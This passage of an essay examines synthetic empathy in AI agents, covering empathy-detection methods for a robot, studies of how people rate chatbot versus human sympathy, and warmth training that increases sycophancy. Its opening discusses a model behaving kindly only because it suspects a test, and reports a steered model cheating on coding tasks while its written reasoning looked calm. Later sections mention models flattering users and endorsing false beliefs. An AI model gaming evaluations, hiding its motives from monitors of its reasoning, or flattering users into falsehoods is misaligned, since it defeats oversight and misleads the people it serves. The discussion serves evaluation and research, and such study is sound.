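An agent that recognizes any of the four tests could spoil it, because recognition changes who is useful to the agent. Suppose a language model has learned about other people's good only by being rewarded for answers that evaluators approve of, and has no other reason to be kind. The experimenter tells it that the user can no longer do anything for it. If the model believes this, its kindness should fade. But if it suspects a test, it still has a reason to seek the experimenter's approval, and the experimenter presumably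 wants to see kindness continue. The model would then stay kind, make the sacrifice and refuse to use the harmful words, just as an agent that valued the user for her own sake would.

Recognizing that a scenario is fictional can also make a good agent look bad. A model that really valued people's wellbeing might conclude that Kyle doesn't exist and that threatening him would hurt nobody, so it would have no reason to hold back.

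Experimenters can't solve this by reading the model's reasoning and discarding the runs in which it mentions a test. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards desperation in the coding tasks, it cheated more often, but its written reasoning still read as calm and methodical. Something can therefore affect what a model does without appearing in what it writes, and a suspicion that the user is fictional could do the same. Ordinary use would give more convincing evidence, because the partner is real and the agent has no reason to doubt it. Experimenters could look, for instance, at how an assistant treats customers who have already cancelled their subscriptions. Even then, they would have to know whether anyone was still rating the replies.

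## How an agent can express care, and how people receive it

Most people will never run an experiment on the robot or chatbot they use. They have to rely on what it tells them, so it matters which expressions of care an agent can truthfully use.

### Three claims in one kind reply

In a sympathetic reply, an agent can claim that it understands its partner's state, that this state will affect what it does, and that it feels something about the partner's state. Between friends these claims usually go together, and people seldom separate them. But a machine may be justified in making only one of them.

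Suppose the cleaning robot's partner gets home at nine, trips over its charging cable and says she can't face one more thing tonight. The robot had been about to ask her to open the back room. It could reply in any of these ways:

| What the reply claims | Reply |
|---|---|
| Understanding | "You sound worn out, and tripping over my cable can't have helped." |
| Understanding and an effect on what it does | "You sound worn out, and tripping over my cable can't have helped. I'll leave the back room until tomorrow." |
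| Understanding, an effect on what it does, and feeling | "You sound worn out, and tripping over my cable can't have helped. I'll leave the back room until tomorrow. I feel awful seeing you like this." |

The robot's claim to understand her is true if she is worn out and the robot says so because it noticed. A robot that told everyone who came in after eight that they sounded worn out would be right about her only by luck. "You sound" is also better than "you are", as it was for the child protection officer on the telephone, because it leaves her free to correct the robot.

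The robot's promise about the back room is true if the robot keeps it and would have asked her to open the door if she hadn't been tired. If the robot was about to dock anyway because its battery was nearly flat, it is taking credit for something it didn't do for her. A chatbot can do less for her, but it can truthfully say that it will keep its answer short because she is tired. Saying that it will be thinking of her tomorrow would be false if it keeps no record of the conversation.

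Even a kept promise doesn't reveal the agent's motive. A help-only learner, which values its partner only for her help, might put off the back room because she opens more doors when she is rested. It could truthfully say "I'll leave the back room until tomorrow", but not "I'll leave it for your sake". An agent should say the latter only if it would still value her rest after she had stopped being useful. The agent's designer may know whether it would, even if the partner doesn't.

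"I feel awful" is true only if the robot feels something. An agent can meet all four conditions for synthetic empathy without feeling anything, so the robot has no good grounds for saying it feels awful. If she asks, it can say that it probably feels nothing but will leave the back room anyway.

"I'm sorry" is harder to classify, because people use it as a courtesy and as a report of a feeling. In *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, Lim and Yalçin (2026) imagine a robot that says "I'm sorry you had a bad day" to a person who then asks whether it really feels sorry. They compare the robot to a theme-park castle, which may have all the right towers but would be more convincingly authentic if its builders had worked as castle builders once did. By analogy, a robot's sorrow would need the right history as well as the right features.

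The features Lim and Yalçin suggest are states of bodily distress, such as a low battery or a hot motor, and a central hub that rates these states as good or bad. They model the hub on the insula, a brain region thought to link the body's condition to emotion. The robot would acquire its history by learning from human caregivers what expressions of praise, prohibition and comfort mean. Lim and a colleague built a basic robot along these lines in 2015. Lim and Yalçin don't claim that such a robot's sorrow would be complete, and they think a list of bad states with a programmed reaction to each would not be enough for feeling.

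They also doubt that anyone should build an authentically sorry robot. It would have to be able to suffer, and it would want to reduce its suffering, perhaps by getting rid of the people who come to it for sympathy. This is a more alarming version of the robot that switches off its microphone when its partner cries. She would be better off with a robot that truthfully promises to leave the back room than with one that feels awful and wants her gone.

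### When to say it

An agent also has to decide whether to say anything. In *When and How to Express Empathy in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Arzate Cruz, Montiel-Vazquez and colleagues (2025) describe whEE, a method for making this decision. They developed it for Haru, a tabletop robot from the Honda Research Institute in Japan.

A language model takes one remark at a time and estimates six cues:

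1. The emotion in it, as two numbers for how pleasant and how intense it is.
2. Whether its overall sentiment is positive, negative or neutral.
3. Whether it is mainly about the speaker, the listener or something else.
4. How strongly it reacts with emotion to the other person.
5. How far it interprets what the other person feels.
6. How far it explores the other person's feelings further.

The model uses these cues to label the remark as seeking empathy, providing it or neither. If the speaker is seeking empathy, the model receives a second prompt to write Haru's reply with a strong emotional reaction, strong interpretation and strong exploration. Otherwise Haru replies as usual.

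The researchers tested the labelling on two sets of conversations held in Haru's presence. In one, two of the researchers told personal stories to twelve volunteers. In the other, thirteen children in four countries talked by video call. The language model Llama 3.3 did best overall, recognizing 81% of the remarks that sought empathy but only 51% of those that provided it, and 68% of those that did neither. On a much larger collection of written messages, smaller models trained for the task did clearly better than Llama.

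The 81% is difficult to interpret because the researchers labelled everything the storytellers said as seeking empathy. One storyteller said he was about to visit his cousin and hadn't known the cousin could afford a house in that neighbourhood. Haru gave an ordinary reply and asked what the house was like, as most people probably would have. The researchers use this exchange to illustrate Haru's regular behaviour, but under their labels it counts as a missed request for empathy.

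People seek empathy even when they aren't unhappy, so a robot that responds only to signs of misery would miss someone with good news. By Llama's estimates, 91% of the remarks seeking empathy in these conversations were about the speaker, but only 58% were negative.

When a storyteller described his surprise party, Haru's response began, "I feel super happy for you". Arzate Cruz and colleagues say that artificial agents cannot truly feel, so by their own account this was untrue. They had asked for strong emotional reactions, and on the scale they use, a reaction counts as strong only if it names an emotion, as "I feel sad for you" does. Asking for weak ones would let Haru respond warmly without claiming to feel anything. It would also be closer to what people do. When the human listeners provided empathy, 60% of their remarks contained no emotional reaction, by Llama's estimates.

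The researchers want Haru to hold back at other times because constant empathy might exhaust people. That is plausible, but two of the three works they cite for it are about medical students and nurses, who give empathy in their jobs rather than receive it. The researchers did not ask anyone who talked to Haru whether they welcomed its restraint, and they list the lack of a user study as a limitation.

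whEE chooses only between two ways of talking. A robot with wheels can also help without saying anything, and often it should. If its partner is half asleep in her chair, the robot can clean another room and spare her the effort of thanking it. But a silent kindness can be puzzling or mistaken. She may find the back room dirty in the morning and conclude that the robot is broken, or she may have guests coming at noon and want it cleaned tonight, however tired she is. When the robot could be wrong about what she wants, it should tell her what it is going to do, so that she can object.

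### How people rate sympathy from machines

Machines are good at expressing care in writing. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots' replies to patients with replies by doctors, nurses and other staff. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic than the staff. Both exceptions were in dermatology. Pooling the usable results gave chatbots an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

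The size of that advantage is uncertain. Results varied greatly between studies, and Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. Four of the studies took their questions from Reddit. In the best known of these, raters called 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathic, compared with under 5% of the physicians' answers, but the physicians were answering strangers on a public forum.

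All the ratings were of text, so doctors got no credit for tone of voice or for sitting down beside the bed. The raters were observers rather than the patients who had asked the questions. Only one study used a validated measure of empathy, although Howick (2025), a co-author of the review, says in the popular article *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that the raters used validated tools. Most studies asked for a score on a single scale. The review is good evidence that observers find a chatbot's written reply kinder than a busy professional's, but weak evidence of how patients would experience those replies.

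The advantage also holds when chatbots are compared with trained crisis responders rather than busy people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that observers preferred the AI replies even when they knew which were which. But these raters, too, were judging sympathy meant for someone else.

### The same words under two labels

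People value a sympathetic reply less if they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to their own emotional experiences. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive feelings and fewer negative ones afterward. Participants valued a reply less when they suspected that its supposed human author had used AI.

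The label reduced some kinds of empathy more than others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary of the research, describes an experiment with replies that emphasized understanding the person, sharing the feeling, or concern and a wish to help. The label made almost no difference for replies that emphasized understanding, but the other two kinds seemed more empathic when participants thought they came from a person.

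This fits the three claims well. People seem willing to believe that a machine has understood them, but they discount its claims to feel or to care. They are right to discount the claim to feel, but whether they are right about the claim to care depends on the machine. A participant who receives a few sentences from a stranger, whether a person or a program, cannot tell from them what that stranger would do for her.

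Some participants also chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had one from AI immediately. A few preferred to wait just to have a person read what they had written, without answering, so better wording from the AI could not have given these participants what they wanted.

### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. In the first three studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a "HUMAN" deck or an "AI" deck and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described events in their own lives, and a person or ChatGPT-4o wrote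 the replies.

| Study | Participants | Human replies written by | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 to 0.84 |
| 3 | 195 students | crisis responders and highly rated members of the public | 62.1% | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 4 | 148 online, own experiences | members of the public | 58.4% | 0.26 |

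Wenger and colleagues call this pattern a paradox. The preference for humans was consistent but mild: participants chose the human somewhat more than half the time, and half is what we would expect if they had no preference. A quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI in most of their trials. The AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies came from people who were good at writing them. Much of its lead in the first two studies may therefore reflect how ordinary the human replies were.

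The results are less paradoxical if choices and ratings measure different things. Participants chose a source before they saw the reply, so their choices showed whom they wanted to hear from, while their ratings showed what they thought of the reply itself. Similarly, someone might prefer a clumsy letter from her brother to a card from a shop, even if she thinks the card is better written.

The other findings fit the same explanation. In Howcroft's review, nearly all the raters were blind to who had written what, so the machine could benefit from its wording without being marked down for its label. Rubin and colleagues kept the wording the same, so only the label could matter. In Wenger's studies both could matter, and ChatGPT's wording was good enough to outweigh any disadvantage from its label. None of these studies compared the machine with a friend. People choosing between their robot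 and a friend or sister would probably have a much clearer preference.

### Whether it matters that nobody is there

Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron and others have argued that the distinction between real and fake empathy is unhelpful. As Wenger and colleagues summarize the argument, what matters is whether the person who receives empathy feels comforted and cared for. AI can provide this for anyone, anywhere, without tiring or looking for reasons to avoid it, as people often do. (Inzlicht and Cameron are also two of the three authors of the choice studies, which they interpret as partly supporting each side.)

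This argument is strong when the alternative is no support at all. A man who can't sleep at three in the morning and has nobody to call may be better off for a kind reply, whatever produced it. Judging by the ratings, people get some comfort from such replies even when they know an AI wrote them.

Anat Perry, one of Rubin's coauthors, has argued that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort, which shows the recipient that they matter to someone. Wenger and colleagues tested part of this and found that people felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, which is consistent with Perry's argument. But participants also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words. If so, the effort they perceived was a false sign that they mattered to someone, because the AI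 would have written an equally careful reply to anyone.

Other critics object to the deception. According to Lim and Yalçin, the theorist Sherry Turkle strongly opposes machines that pretend to have emotions. That objection applies to a robot that says "I feel awful seeing you like this", but much less to one that says "You sound worn out" after it has detected that the person sounds tired.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a published reply to Perry, argues that the value of empathy can't depend solely on the recipient's attitude to whoever gives it. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI empathy merely because people distrust it. But it also counts against judging empathy only by how the recipient feels. By the same reasoning, a user's confidence in a program does not turn its simulated sympathy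 into care. A parent's care includes getting up in the night when her child is ill, which benefits him even if he resents her.

Inzlicht and others are right that comfort is worth having from any source, but as their critics point out, people want more than comfort from empathy. Comfort may be enough for a single bad evening, but someone who will depend on an agent for years has more reason to ask what it would give up for them.

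Sympathy from machines may also make human sympathy less valuable. Perry warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow". The finding that people discount a human reply when they suspect AI help supports her warning. For example, a friend who writes a condolence letter herself may now have to convince the reader that she did.

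### What warmth can cost

Training a model to sound caring can make it less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026; preprint 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly, without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on questions with known answers.

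Warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives 10 to 30. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. It rose to 11.9 points when the question came with a statement that the user was sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the researchers' illustration, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets a sympathetic answer that agrees.

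Several checks suggest that the warmth itself caused the problem. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become less capable in general. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

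One explanation Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation. People soften bad news and tell white lies to keep a friendship comfortable. A model that learns to write like a warm person may learn to do this too, even from examples meant to keep every fact unchanged.

The models are now old, and more elaborate training may avoid some of the damage. Questions that combine sadness, a false belief and a matter of fact may also be fairly rare. But the result agrees with two earlier ones, the "loving" vector that made Claude encourage a frightened person's delusion and the GPT-4o update that flattered users. In each case the model became more agreeable without becoming better for the user. An agent that valued a sad user's wellbeing would answer her questions about medicine at least as carefully as anyone else's.

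Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They say it is an open question whether either method would keep a model both warm and accurate. Language models often follow a reply template that tends to validate the user's feelings before giving any information. This may make it harder to preserve both qualities, because a model can easily go from accepting a feeling to accepting the belief behind it.

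### Coming to depend on it

Warm replies may also encourage people to rely too much on a machine. *Tool or Companion?*, an article on preventing psychological harm from chatbots, says that users come to mistake simulated empathy for genuine emotional responsiveness, and that this is one of the main reasons they treat chatbots as human. Dependence could plausibly begin this way, but the claim is not a measure of how often it does.

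The studies of choices and ratings can't provide that measurement. Wenger's participants read at most twenty replies each, and those who wrote about their own lives read at most two. The researchers point out that people may avoid AI empathy less as they get used to it, and cite evidence that good experiences with AI reduce aversion to it. The mild preference for human sympathy might therefore disappear in someone who talks to a chatbot every night. To find out whether that harms them, experimenters would have to assign people to warmer or cooler versions of a chatbot for months and measure both how much they liked the replies and how often they saw their friends.

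What a developer rewards probably matters here. An agent rewarded for each comforting conversation, like the robot rewarded for each of its own kind acts, would lose reward whenever its partner called her sister instead. It could express care truthfully and still have an incentive to keep her talking.

Developers ask for warmth in their models. Ibrahim and colleagues quote the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, which called for models to be "empathetic" and "engaging". They also quote Anthropic's 2024 account of Claude's character, which referred to a "warm relationship" with users. "Engaging" is the riskiest of these words, because it also describes a chatbot that someone can't stop talking to. None of these words specifies which of the three claims a model may make.

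A more exact instruction would be for the model to show that it has understood, say what it will do differently as a result, and avoid claiming feelings that nobody can confirm. A model following this instruction could tell the person who feels down about everything that this sounds like a bad week, keep the answer short, and still say that the Earth is round.
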